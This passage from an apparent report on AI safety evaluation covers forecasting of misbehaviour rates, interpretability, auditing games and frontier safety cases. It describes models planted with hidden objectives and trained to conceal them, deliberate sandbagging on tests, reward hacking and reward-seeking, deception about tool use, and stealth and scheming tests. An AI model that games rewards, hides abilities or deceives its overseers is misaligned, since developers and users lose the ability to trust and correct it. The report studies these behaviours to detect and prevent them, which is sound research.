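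Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one reply would be harmful in a deployment of up to 500,000 prompts. This overall chance can be high even if the chance for each prompt is tiny. If 100,000 prompts each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance that at least one of them does is 63%. With 1,000 test prompts, forecasts of the overall chance were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

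Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on held-back data. The large sets of prompts stood in for real use, but they came from the same source as the prompts used to make the forecasts. Real attackers change their prompts when the first ones fail, and the study did not test what happens then. A safety case needs the quantity that was forecast, and few other methods supply it. But a developer who used it would have to leave a margin much larger than a factor of ten and argue separately that future prompts will resemble past ones.

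### Misbehaviour in real use

OpenAI has compared forecasts of its models' behaviour with how the models later behaved with real users. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) start with conversations that people had with the company's previous model. They cut each conversation off after a message from the user and let the new model write the next reply. An AI grader counts how many replies show each kind of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool, and these counts are the forecast. After release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model for comparison.

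Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 and fixed their forecasts before looking at the actual rates. They had also preregistered their hypotheses. The forecasts were blind but not strictly made in advance, because they used an improvement the researchers had made to the method after the model's release. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the researchers worked out afterwards what the method would have predicted. Across all three models, the correlation between the logarithms of the predicted and actual rates was 0.91.

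That figure makes the method look better than it is. Some kinds of misbehaviour are much more common than others, whichever model people use, so a forecaster who assumed that nothing would change from one model to the next could also get a high correlation. Williams and colleagues' first preregistered hypothesis was that the simulation would beat such a forecast, and the results gave it no support (p = 0.66). The results narrowly supported their second hypothesis, that the simulation would beat forecasts from OpenAI's standard safety tests, which use prompts that had made earlier models misbehave (p = 0.047).

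| Kinds of misbehaviour | Simulation beat "no change" | Simulation beat the standard tests |
|---|---|---|
| All | 11 of 20 | 6 of 9 |
| Rate changed by a factor of less than 1.5 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 5 |
| Rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more | 8 of 11 | 4 of 4 |

The bottom row is encouraging, because a developer most needs a warning when something changes. But nobody knows before release which rates will change, so the developer cannot use the simulation only for those. And if the two forecasts were equally good, the simulation would still win at least eight of 11 comparisons about one time in nine. The results on direction are more convincing. For misbehaviours whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted 84% of the time whether they would become more or less common.

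The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the reward in training that had first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, 21 times as many. At that rate, a hospital that makes 500 requests a day would have one case every six days, instead of the predicted one every four months.

They then looked for the cause by running GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own period of use. This should have removed the error if the method had failed because people asked the new model for different things, but most of the error remained. The larger problem was that the simulation did not reproduce the real environment, especially tools such as web search, whose results depend on the state of the world. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5. Engineers can work on a known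 fault in a simulator, but this diagnosis was made after the fact and still needs to be tested on the next release.

Chan had raised the possibility that nobody can predict test results well enough for regulators to learn much from scoring individual developers. The OpenAI results suggest that useful forecasts are possible for fairly common misbehaviour. They also suggest that a regulator should score a developer's forecasts against a forecast of no change, because a correlation of 0.91 would otherwise look like evidence of deep understanding.

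Many safety cases depend on how often a model misbehaves in real use, but the forecast is only of the rate the grader will report. If the grader misses a clever lie in the simulation, it will probably miss it in real use too, and the predicted and measured rates will still agree. The data also leave out business customers and anyone who reaches the model through their own software, as a hospital would. The rates are also not low enough for grave harms. The preregistered threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour was about three in 100,000, which is 30 times the hospital's limit for seriously wrong doses.

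Outsiders can run a version of the method. Williams and colleagues repeated it with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and got weaker but still informative forecasts.

### Estimates from a model's internals

Both methods depend on observing the model's outputs. Other research tries to calculate a model's behaviour from its weights.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross and colleagues, 2024) used mathematical proofs to guarantee how accurate a model would be. Gross and colleagues trained 151 very small language models to read a few numbers and give the largest. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are about 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can prove how accurate such a model is by trying them all. A real language model has far too many possible inputs for that, so they looked for shorter proofs that use an understanding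 of how the model works. These small models attend mostly to the largest number and copy it to the output. Across the 102 proof strategies they tried, shorter proofs generally guaranteed a lower accuracy, but a better understanding of the model raised the guarantee for a proof of the same length.

The guarantee is the right kind of claim for a safety case because it covers inputs that nobody has tried. But the models were one-layer toy models, and the task had an exact right answer. Even there, the proofs had to allow for many small irregularities in the weights that nobody could explain. In the worst case these irregularities add up, and larger models would have far more of them.

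The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, looks for good estimates rather than proofs. In 2024 its researchers Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton estimated how often random inputs would make language models with one, two and four layers produce particular rare words. They chose words with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which they had measured with over four billion samples. Each estimation method was then limited to about 65,000 samples. Ordinary sampling of that size would miss a one-in-a-million output 94% of the time.

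Two approaches did better than ordinary sampling. One searches for inputs that make the rare word likely, then corrects for having favoured those inputs. The other fits a statistical distribution to the model's internal values and calculates how often they would produce the word. The search performed better, which is awkward for ARC's larger aim because a search can fail if a model misbehaves only on inputs that are nearly impossible to find, such as those with a secret password.

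ARC has since concentrated on estimates that need no samples of the model's behaviour. For example, take an artificial neuron that passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. If its inputs follow a standard bell curve, calculus gives an average output of 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Averaging its outputs for 1,000 random inputs would typically give an error of about 0.018. For a whole network, ARC's method calculates the average, spread and finer details of the distribution of values in one layer, uses them to calculate the same things for the next layer, and continues to the output. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* reports that, for multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network, this method reaches a given accuracy with less computing than sampling.

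The essay's rule for such estimates is never to assume that unchecked cases resemble checked ones. Its example is estimating the average score of the numbers up to 2^30, about a billion, where a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose you check 1,000 numbers and find 520 of the first kind and 480 of the second. Sampling gives an average of 0.04. ARC's kind of estimator assumes that the unchecked numbers balance out unless there is a reason for them not to, so it divides the surplus of 40 by a billion. The result is practically zero, which is much closer to the truth. This approach is attractive for AI safety because a model might have learned to behave well in exactly the cases people check.

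This work bears directly on testing parts separately. According to the essay, no single neuron can be deceptive, so checking neurons one by one would miss deception, which arises from how they interact. ARC therefore wants to divide a model into pieces that are each simple and that cannot "conspire", and it builds many of its estimates from terms it has reason to treat as uncorrelated. The hospital has the same problem on a larger scale when it wants to multiply the failure rates of the model and the checker, since their failures may be correlated.

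If ARC succeeded, it could estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure without having seen one, an estimate that safety cases for powerful models lack, but it is a long way from doing so. The method for perceptrons works on average over networks with random weights and random inputs. Training gives a network structure that random weights lack, and ARC does not yet fully understand even one interesting example of how to use that structure in an estimate. It has spent little time on realistic inputs, such as the questions people ask a chatbot, or on defining mathematically the behaviour to rule out. It also expects that it will need to monitor the network throughout training, because someone could in principle scramble a finished network so that nothing useful can be learned from its weights.

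### Theories of what training produces

Some researchers try to predict how training will change a model before they run it. Reinforcement learning resembles natural selection in that behaviour that earns more reward becomes more common. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) turns the comparison into a forecast. Suppose a share π of a model's replies shows some behaviour, and that these replies score g standard deviations better than the alternatives. If L is the log-odds of the behaviour, ln(π/(1 − π)), then

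dL/dt ≈ 2κηgπ(1 − π),

where κη is a constant that measures how fast this kind of training works. If g is positive the behaviour spreads, and if it is negative the behaviour dies out. Developers can measure π and g before the training starts, from a few dozen groups of replies. Reflection AI found the constant from one completed run and then used it for all the others.

A related equation predicts how much the reward will rise. Over 318 training runs, its predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, explaining 62% of the variation. Predictions based on the model's best score out of several attempts at the start of training had a correlation of 0.46, explaining 21%. The equation for behaviour also predicted whether various faults would grow or shrink under different reward rules, and Reflection AI used such predictions to change the rules and remove unnecessary formatting.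 Every input to the forecasts except the constant came from before the run being predicted. This is a much stricter test than fitting a curve to each finished run, but less strict than registering forecasts with an outsider.

Rare behaviour is harder to measure than a common fault such as unnecessary formatting, which is easy to see in a few hundred replies. If a developer measures 50 groups of 16 replies, a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 replies has only an 8% chance of appearing, so the developer can't measure π or g. The equation suggests that such a behaviour will spread very slowly at first, since π(1 − π) is nearly zero. Relying on that would be risky, because a model can carry over what it learns in one situation to another.

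*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes games in which an agent can use a familiar key, which usually works, or switch to a hammer. How often the agent tried the hammer at a given decision during training barely predicted whether that decision improved. In one run, the agent never tried the hammer under one of the game's rules during training, yet its probability of switching to the hammer under that rule rose by 93 percentage points. It had presumably learned the value of switching from other situations. Forecasting each behaviour separately in each situation would have missed this change.

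The most ambitious work concerns reward-seeking, in which a model aims for whatever earns a high score instead of the task its developers intended. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking. Van der Weij and colleagues tested the framework on several training set-ups and models.

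The reasoning behind the prediction is that if training covers 100 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one of them earns reward in about 1% of the training, while a habit of working out what the grader wants can earn it in all 100. *Physics of RL* reaches the same conclusion with a toy model, in which reward-seeking wins if the training is varied enough, even if it is very rare at the start. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety is required. With both quantities on logarithmic scales, the boundary between the cases where reward-seeking wins and those where it doesn't is roughly a straight line.

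Evidence from full-sized models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI used invented documents to teach versions of OpenAI's o3, taken from different points in one training run, that their grader wanted one thing and that users or developers wanted another. In July 2026, they reported that later versions were more inclined to side with the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

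One failed replication on a different model does not refute the theory, because Olmo's training may have been less varied or shorter. Researchers could test whether variety explains the difference by measuring it in several training programmes and predicting which of the resulting models will seek reward. A correct prediction would help a developer choose the safer way of training, but a safety case would still have to show how often the finished model puts what its grader rewards ahead of what its users want.

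## Outside testing compared with access to a model's internals

A developer who suspects that a model has a hidden flaw can question the model, look inside it, or search its training data. To find out how much each method adds, researchers plant a flaw in a model and test whether auditors can find it without being told what it is.

### Levels of access

In 2024, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading commercial models could do little more than send prompts and read the replies. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors should have much more access. White-box access is a broad term for access to a model's weights, internal activity or training data, but Casper and colleagues put training data in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. They also added an intermediate grade between prompting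 alone and white-box access.

| Access | What auditors receive | What they could do with the hospital's language model |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs they choose | Request doses for invented patients |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each word | See how close the model came to writing a wrong dose |
| White-box | Weights, internal activity and the ability to train the model further | Calculate which wording is most likely to produce an overdose |
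| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results | Look for outdated dose tables in the training data |

Black-box auditors find only the failures that their prompts provoke. Auditors with access to the weights can calculate how each small change to a prompt affects the chance of a harmful reply, and keep the changes that raise it. This often produces gibberish that no person would think of trying. They can also train the model further, which can reveal abilities that safety training hid but did not remove, sometimes after only a few harmful examples.

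Casper and colleagues also hoped that inspecting a model's internals could show that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model flatters its users' political views. Black-box tests can only collect answers that look fair. If no classifier could tell from the model's internal activity whether a user is liberal or conservative, that would be good evidence that the model isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics. But a capable model's internal activity will nearly always reflect something so obvious about a conversation, and if one classifier fails to find the information, a better one may still succeed.

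Companies worry that auditors with access to a model's internals might leak the model. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses on the developer's computers without copying the weights, or having them work on site, as nuclear inspectors do.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least black-box access. Black-box tests show how a system actually behaves, and the same methods work on any kind of model. This is an advantage because explanations of a model's internals can be mistaken. If a system produces an overdose in a test, auditors know it can do so without having to interpret its internals. The paper leaves open when auditors need more than black-box access.

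### Seeing inside without having parts to test

Casper and colleagues also complain that black-box access prevents auditors from studying a system's components separately. If a chatbot refuses to help a poisoner, an outsider can't tell whether the model declined or a filter blocked its answer. Auditors with access to both the model and the filter could test each alone, and learn what the model does when somebody gets past the filter. But they can do this only because the developer built the filter as a separate part. Auditors given every weight in the hospital's language model would have billions of numbers and no specification for any of them.

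Testers can also test a part without seeing inside it. They can run 200,000 doses through the dose-limit checker without reading its code, because the checker has a clear boundary and a specification. An experiment showing that inspection helps auditors therefore supports white-box access, but it doesn't show that anyone can divide a model into testable parts.

### The auditing game of 2025

The best-known experiment is an auditing game that Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They gave a model a hidden motive, which was to exploit the errors of reward models, the programs that score a model's replies during training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain how the motive was planted in two stages:

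1. The model trained on text that included invented documents about a supposed University of Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 biases that all reward models were said to share, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes and a dislike of advising people to see a doctor.
2. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases in its replies and to conceal that it was doing so.

Four teams of auditors had to find the one motive behind dozens of odd habits in a model, and three succeeded (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*).

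Access to the training data seems to have mattered most here, although the result looks like a success for interpretability. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the interpretability tools that helped auditors win the game in earlier experiments did so by helping them trace the odd behaviour back to the data. In later versions with AI auditors, one such tool worked only if its makers had trained it on the same invented documents as the model, so it may have served mainly as a complicated way to search those documents.

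The game is therefore clearer evidence for the value of outside-the-box access than for the value of reading a network's internals. It provides no evidence about whether a network's parts can be tested separately, since a team could win by naming the motive without isolating anything in the network. Four teams are also too few to measure how much each kind of access helps, and people can't play again once they know the answer.

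### Audits of many models

Researchers can repeat an auditing game as often as they like when the auditors are AIs. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in a model with 70 billion parameters, including flattery, made-up citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents that described the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways, which made 56 models in all. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 audited each model 16 times with each set of tools, and won if any of its ten final guesses was right.

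The most successful tools worked without access to the model's internals. They changed the format of the conversation, for instance by having the model continue raw text or write the user's next message, while a second AI supplied many varied prompts.

| Tools added to ordinary chat | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a second AI | 58.0% |
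| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a second AI | 53.2% |
| Completing a reply that the auditor has begun, with prompts from a second AI | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without the second AI | 34.5–35.0% |
| Changing internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

Internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. With the stronger training against confessing, auditors with internal tools did nearly four percentage points worse than auditors who could only chat.

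Results varied widely between models. One model was biased against AI regulation, and ordinary chat exposed this in only one of 16 audits. A tool that lists the features active inside the model raised this to eight by pointing the auditor towards AI policy, while two of the outside tools each exposed it in 15. Another model gave only praise to people from Anthropic. No internal tool helped expose this, but when the auditor made the model write users' messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, which revealed the behaviour.

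Part of the problem was how the auditor used its tools. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the auditor wasted effort investigating those faults. In other audits, it had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model, so a more capable one might get more from the same internal tools. These results are good evidence of how well the tools work for today's auditors, but weaker evidence of how much a model's internals could reveal.

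Even the best of these audits would add little to a safety case. Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a hidden flaw. If an audit finds such flaws 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance to about 4.5%. For the hardest group in AuditBench, where the average success rate was 22%, a clean result lowers it only to about 8%. Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, so the results also don't show how often auditors would report a flaw in a model that has none.

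Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found similarly mixed results with medical models in *How to Train Your Model Organism*. They trained a small open model to favour lower doses for Asian patients, more aggressive treatment for young patients, or a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women. An AI auditor saw ten biased answers and could then question each of 163 such models. Three internal tools helped the auditor identify the racial bias, but steering towards honesty lowered its score on the age bias by 0.21 on a scale from 1 to 5. Outside questioning worked best on models that mentioned the patient's race, sex or age when they wrote out their reasoning (a correlation of 0.79).

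This is a reason for a hospital to read the model's reasoning before paying for anything more elaborate. But if a model were biased about doses and never mentioned the reason, the bias would be much harder to catch from outside.

### Models that hide their abilities

Outside questioning did badly when the hidden property was an ability. A model can hide an ability by sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming in a test. This could make a dangerous model look harmless. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and another team tried to identify those two. The other three had harmless oddities or weaknesses that could mislead the auditors, so this game, unlike AuditBench, tested for false alarms.

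After 160 hours without being allowed to train the models, the auditors had classified only one of the five correctly. They suspected all three sound models, and the only model they thought fit for release was a sandbagger. The result shows that they had no reliable method, but it doesn't show that they were worse than chance, since someone tossing a coin for each model would do that badly about one time in five. Classifiers for detecting signs of deception in the models' internal activity would have led to somewhat better answers, but they also raised false alarms, and the auditors didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

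The auditors then had another 80 hours in which they could train the models, and got two right. Training on a single correct answer to a test question brought out the full ability of both sandbagging models. But it sometimes improved the sound models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. The auditors also ran out of time before trying it on every test.

In this method, auditors train the model a little and then test it from outside again. They need to be able to change the weights, but they don't need to understand them. Taylor and colleagues recommend it to developers who only want to measure a model's real ability, who can use it without settling whether the model was hiding anything. The result supports giving auditors more access, but it isn't evidence for testing parts separately, because the auditors retrain and retest the whole model at once. It comes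 from one team of auditors and only a few models, so nobody can turn it into a detection rate.

### Turning internal activity into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the 2025 game with a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words. It uses two further copies of the model. One turns a list of internal numbers into a short text, and the other tries to recover the numbers from the text alone. Training rewards texts that allow an accurate reconstruction, which the researchers measure as

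1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average).

The score reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the texts left out between a fifth and two-fifths of the variation. The score doesn't measure whether a text is true, and some texts contained made-up details. There is some evidence that the texts describe things the model uses. When Claude was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", the researchers rewrote the text to be about a mouse, converted it back into numbers and added the difference to the model's activity. The rhyme changed about half the time.

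In the auditing game, an AI auditor with this tool found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data. With other tools it succeeded less than 3% of the time. The texts sometimes named the invented Oxford study. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that a model's internals can reveal a motive that doesn't show in its answers.

The success rate is still low. If each attempt has an independent 12% chance, 20 attempts would have a 92% chance of finding the motive at least once. But about 18 of the 20 reports would be wrong, and a real auditor would have to work out which to believe. The researchers also knew from earlier work roughly where in the network to look. When they trained the tool on a later layer, the texts mentioned particular biases but not the idea connecting them.

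The training data remained very useful. An auditor that could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents, did better than one that could search all of it, because the first auditor looked in the right place almost immediately. The text tool did not improve results in that setting.

The tool has also helped with a flaw that nobody planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The tool's texts suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which somebody had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language. Engineers would recognise this as good fault-finding, although people had first noticed the fault from outside, and the repair was to the data rather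 than to a component of the network.

### Planted and natural flaws

The Russian answers are one case, and nearly all the success rates come from tests on flaws that researchers planted. Planted flaws may be easier to find, according to Sheshadri and colleagues, because training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and readable part of its internal activity, whereas a flaw that develops during ordinary training may be spread more widely. Planted flaws can also be harder to find. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to sandbag, so the models could do it without reasoning about it in writing, whereas a model that developed the habit by itself might write out such reasoning.

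The training can also damage the model in ways that distort the comparison between tools. Wang and colleagues re-examined 80 published models that followed a hidden rule, for example about whether to buy a car. The original training had made the models' written reasoning easy to distinguish from the unaltered model's. Wang and colleagues retrained them with a gentler method. They then tested the logit lens, a tool that reads internal activity as if it were about to become a word. It improved most at revealing the rule in the models that recovered most of their general ability.

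So a realistic model was sometimes easier to inspect than a damaged one, but the medical models showed no consistent pattern. Among the models with the racial bias, an internal tool found more in those that had kept more medical knowledge. Among the models with the bias about women, it found less in those that had kept better conversational ability. A developer therefore can't apply a standard correction to a success rate measured on planted flaws, and should be wary of using that rate in a safety case as if it applied to natural flaws.

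### Where interpretability stands

Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months. The team's main aim had been to explain models completely by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. This has proved difficult, but turning internal activity into text has gone better. Anthropic now uses tools that do this to monitor its models, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. One obstacle is the amount of computation they need, since the tool from the auditing game writes hundreds of words or word-pieces for every point it reads in a conversation.

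The abandoned priority, a complete account of a model's components and their interactions, matters most to engineering-style safety because it is roughly what engineers would need to test a network in parts. The team has instead made progress with tools that read the state of a whole model. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier and explained it in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Two teams' priorities don't prove that the original aim is impossible, but both teams had good reason to want it to succeed.

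Lindsey also gives a reason to expect inspection to become more important. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AuditBench's good results for outside questioning came from an older model. If future models write down less of what influences them, auditors will lose the clues that worked best on the medical models.

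Some researchers are more hopeful about finding parts. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that most neurons can now be understood, even in models with trillions of parameters. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. On this view, researchers were wrong to conclude that networks pack unrelated concepts together arbitrarily. In one early image network, almost no neurons in the last layer made sense, but 99% to 100% did after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data.

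If Cammarata is right, the overlap between features is a smaller obstacle to testing them separately than it seemed. But a neuron that people can understand may still have no specification, and deception could still arise from interactions among many such neurons. An older post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, raised the same problem for AI built from written rules, which may be transparent with 200 rules but not with 100,000. Researchers could begin to test this in neural networks by writing down what each neuron in a group should do, then letting outsiders choose new inputs, including rare combinations, on which the descriptions might fail.

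## Safety cases written for frontier models

Companies and researchers have written several safety cases for the most capable AI models. Most of them carefully break the safety argument into parts, but rely on tests of the whole model's behavior rather than separate tests of its components.

### Six steps and four kinds of argument

Much of this work builds on the framework that Clymer and colleagues proposed in 2024. For the dosing assistant, its six steps might look like this:

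| Step | What the hospital would write |
|---|---|
| Define the system and the decision | The four components, for use on two wards for one year |
| Specify unacceptable outcomes | A fatal overdose, or a fatal delay in treatment |
| Justify assumptions about the setting | Outsiders cannot alter patient records or the table of limits |
| Divide the system into subsystems | The retriever, the model with its checker, and the pharmacist |
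| Assess each subsystem alone | How often the model and checker together let an overdose through |
| Assess combinations | What happens when the retriever's wrong weight reaches everyone else |

The hospital can put the model and the checker in one subsystem, as Clymer and colleagues do with an AI agent and its monitor. It then doesn't have to assume that the two fail independently, but testing them together takes far more requests than testing the checker alone.

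Developers can also give each claim a probability and combine these into an overall estimate. Clymer and colleagues suggest a limit of 0.1% on the chance of a catastrophe while the system is in use. For one year of use, that is 10,000 times looser than the limit of one in ten million in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues. Both figures are only illustrations, but a system could easily meet the first and fail the second.

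The framework offers four kinds of argument that a subsystem is safe:

- Inability: the AI could not cause the harm even without restrictions. Testers train it to do easier stand-in tasks and show that it still fails.
- Control: the AI could not cause the harm with the existing safeguards in place.
- Trustworthiness: the AI could cause the harm but would not, because it reliably behaves as intended.
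- Deference: AI advisers, which people have found at least as credible as human experts, judge the AI to be safe.

Control arguments fit the engineering approach best, because safeguards such as the dose-limit checker are parts engineers can specify and test. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to begin with inability arguments and move down the list as models became more powerful. They rated 16 example arguments for practicality, strength and suitability for very powerful systems, and none got the top rating on all three. Monitoring, testbeds and reading the model's written reasoning were rated highest, although the newest models write out less of their reasoning.

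### Google DeepMind's scheming case

In 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published one of the most explicit safety cases so far, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. They argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming while the company used it internally. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, led by Stephen Barrett, the argument rests on two claims. The first is that a scheming model would need both stealth equal to that of the most skilled people and basic situational awareness, which means knowing and being able to use facts about its own situation. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

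| Claim | Evidence offered | Reviewers' judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm requires top human-level stealth | A comparison with employees under ordinary oversight | An intuitive analogy, with real accidents counting against it |
| Severe harm requires basic situational awareness | Two earlier works on how AI might deceive its developers | Awareness matters for safety, but nothing establishes "basic" as the threshold |
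| The model lacks such stealth | Five tests, with human scores for comparison | Moderate support on these tasks, weak support for real use |
| The model lacks such awareness | Eleven tests, with a minimum pass rate | Moderate support on these tasks, weak support for real use |

If severe harm really requires both abilities, it is enough to show that one is missing. This seems to make the case stronger, because it would fail only if the tests were wrong about both. The reviewers doubted that both were needed. For example, a deployment might give the model information that it would otherwise have had to work out. Suppose the tests leave a 10% chance that the model has enough stealth and a 10% chance that it has enough awareness. The chance that the model could cause severe harm is then:

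| Abilities needed for severe harm | If the two errors are independent | If they always occur together |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1% | 10% |
| Either one | 19% | 10% |

The favourable figure of 1% depends on a premise that the reviewers rejected. It also depends on multiplying the failure rates of the two sets of tests, which is valid only if they fail independently, and nobody has shown that they do. Both sets measure performance on stand-in tasks, so a model that deliberately underperformed could pass both.

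### Tests and thresholds in the DeepMind case

The number of tests also makes the evidence look more varied than it is. Nine of the eleven awareness tests check whether the model notices that it must change a settings file to finish a task, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. A model could also fail them because it gives up easily or uses its tools badly. No test covers awareness that builds up over several sessions.

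Only two of the five stealth tests gave the claim real support. One of the weaker tests measured whether models could steer people's decisions, and the models did so undetected 35% to 56% of the time. The reviewers thought this tested persuasion more than stealth. The pass mark for stealth was human performance, but only a few people had taken the tests and their scores varied widely. In their later study of a robot company, Barrett and colleagues note that the comparison with humans gave the opposite of the expected result on two of the five tasks. The reviewers also said that Google DeepMind had chosen the minimum pass rate for awareness arbitrarily, so nobody could say why a slightly better score would have been dangerous.

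More broadly, the reviewers complained that the case omitted much of what engineers would expect. It left unclear whether "AI model" included the language model's tools and memory, and whether "internal deployment" meant use at Google DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It did not define severe harm, so the reviewers had to supply the $1 billion threshold themselves, with at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties as alternatives. Its conclusion was meant to hold for the model's immediate successors for four months, but the case specified no measurable change that would invalidate it sooner. Meanwhile, the company had commercial reasons to improve some of the abilities that the case described as missing, since an agent that understands its situation is more useful.

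The reviewers challenged the comparison with employees by pointing to severe harm that people had caused under ordinary oversight. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 bad code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. Neither accident involved stealth. These accidents refute the case's headline claim that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". They are weaker evidence against the narrower claim about scheming, because controls that miss an honest mistake may still catch repeated sabotage. But a model that needed to get only one bad change past the controls would not have to be as skilled as the best human saboteur.

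The six reviewers spent about four person-months on the work, mostly without the developer's help. They could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case in deciding to deploy the model or meant it only as research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which is harsh for a research paper. They also praised the company for publishing the argument and the tests. The review shows that the published evidence is too weak for a high-stakes decision, but not that the model could cause severe harm.

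The reviewers also argued that good test results are not enough without evidence about how the company develops and oversees its models. Google DeepMind might have had such evidence internally.

### The robot company

In the August 2026 exercise that led to the call for component safety cases, Barrett and colleagues worked from the point of view of a customer, an imaginary company called RobotCorp that makes robots to work alongside people in car factories and laboratories. RobotCorp already has an adequate safety case for code that people write, so the team had to cover only the new risks from the Gemini 2.5 coding agent.

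The Google DeepMind team first considered letting everyone at RobotCorp use the model, but their safety case could not support that, so they limited use to the product development team. They also widened the system to include code checks, the company's development process, and changes to the robots that would limit the damage if harmful code got through. They still did not have enough evidence to justify deployment, so they narrowed the decision again, to whether RobotCorp should invest in developing the controls and collecting evidence for a later decision.

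This safety case is closer to engineering practice than the one it started from, because most of the argument rests on controls that RobotCorp could test. The company assures its own configuration of the agent and makes no claim about the underlying model. The case is valid for three months, and a change of model, for instance to a Gemini 2.6, would suspend the agent's permission to add code until the company had rechecked the agent.

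None of the controls existed, so the team could not test any. The team listed 18 doubts about its safety case, and 17 still applied at the end. One serious doubt was about the claim that four properties together were enough, which holds only if no single cause could defeat all four. Another was that the team had not derived its numerical target of one in 10,000. The team had also kept parts of Google DeepMind's argument as extra support, although it described that argument elsewhere as flawed, and it planned to remove those parts.

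Comparing the case with guidance on human insiders revealed hazards the team had missed, such as an AI that influences employees or helps a malicious employee gain skills. Barrett and colleagues count the analysis's repeated changes to the design and the decision as a success. The team did not estimate what the controls would cost or whether the agent would save more than that, which a real company would also want to know.

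### The dispute over method

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), safety engineers at the University of York, think that much of this work uses the term "safety case" without following the practice. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, they criticise what they call alignment safety cases, including the framework by Clymer and colleagues, mainly because these cases justify a model only when it is ready for release. They argue that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, not because the aircraft didn't crash in tests. They therefore think an AI safety case should begin before training, with decisions such as what to leave out of the training data, and continue until the developer retires the model.

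They also reject Clymer and colleagues' proposal for a "risk case" against the system. The risk case's inventor meant it to replace the safety case, and Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea. That history is a fair correction, but it doesn't show that a second document arguing that the system is unsafe would be useless. The three counter-cases in the Google DeepMind review served much the same purpose and revealed real gaps.

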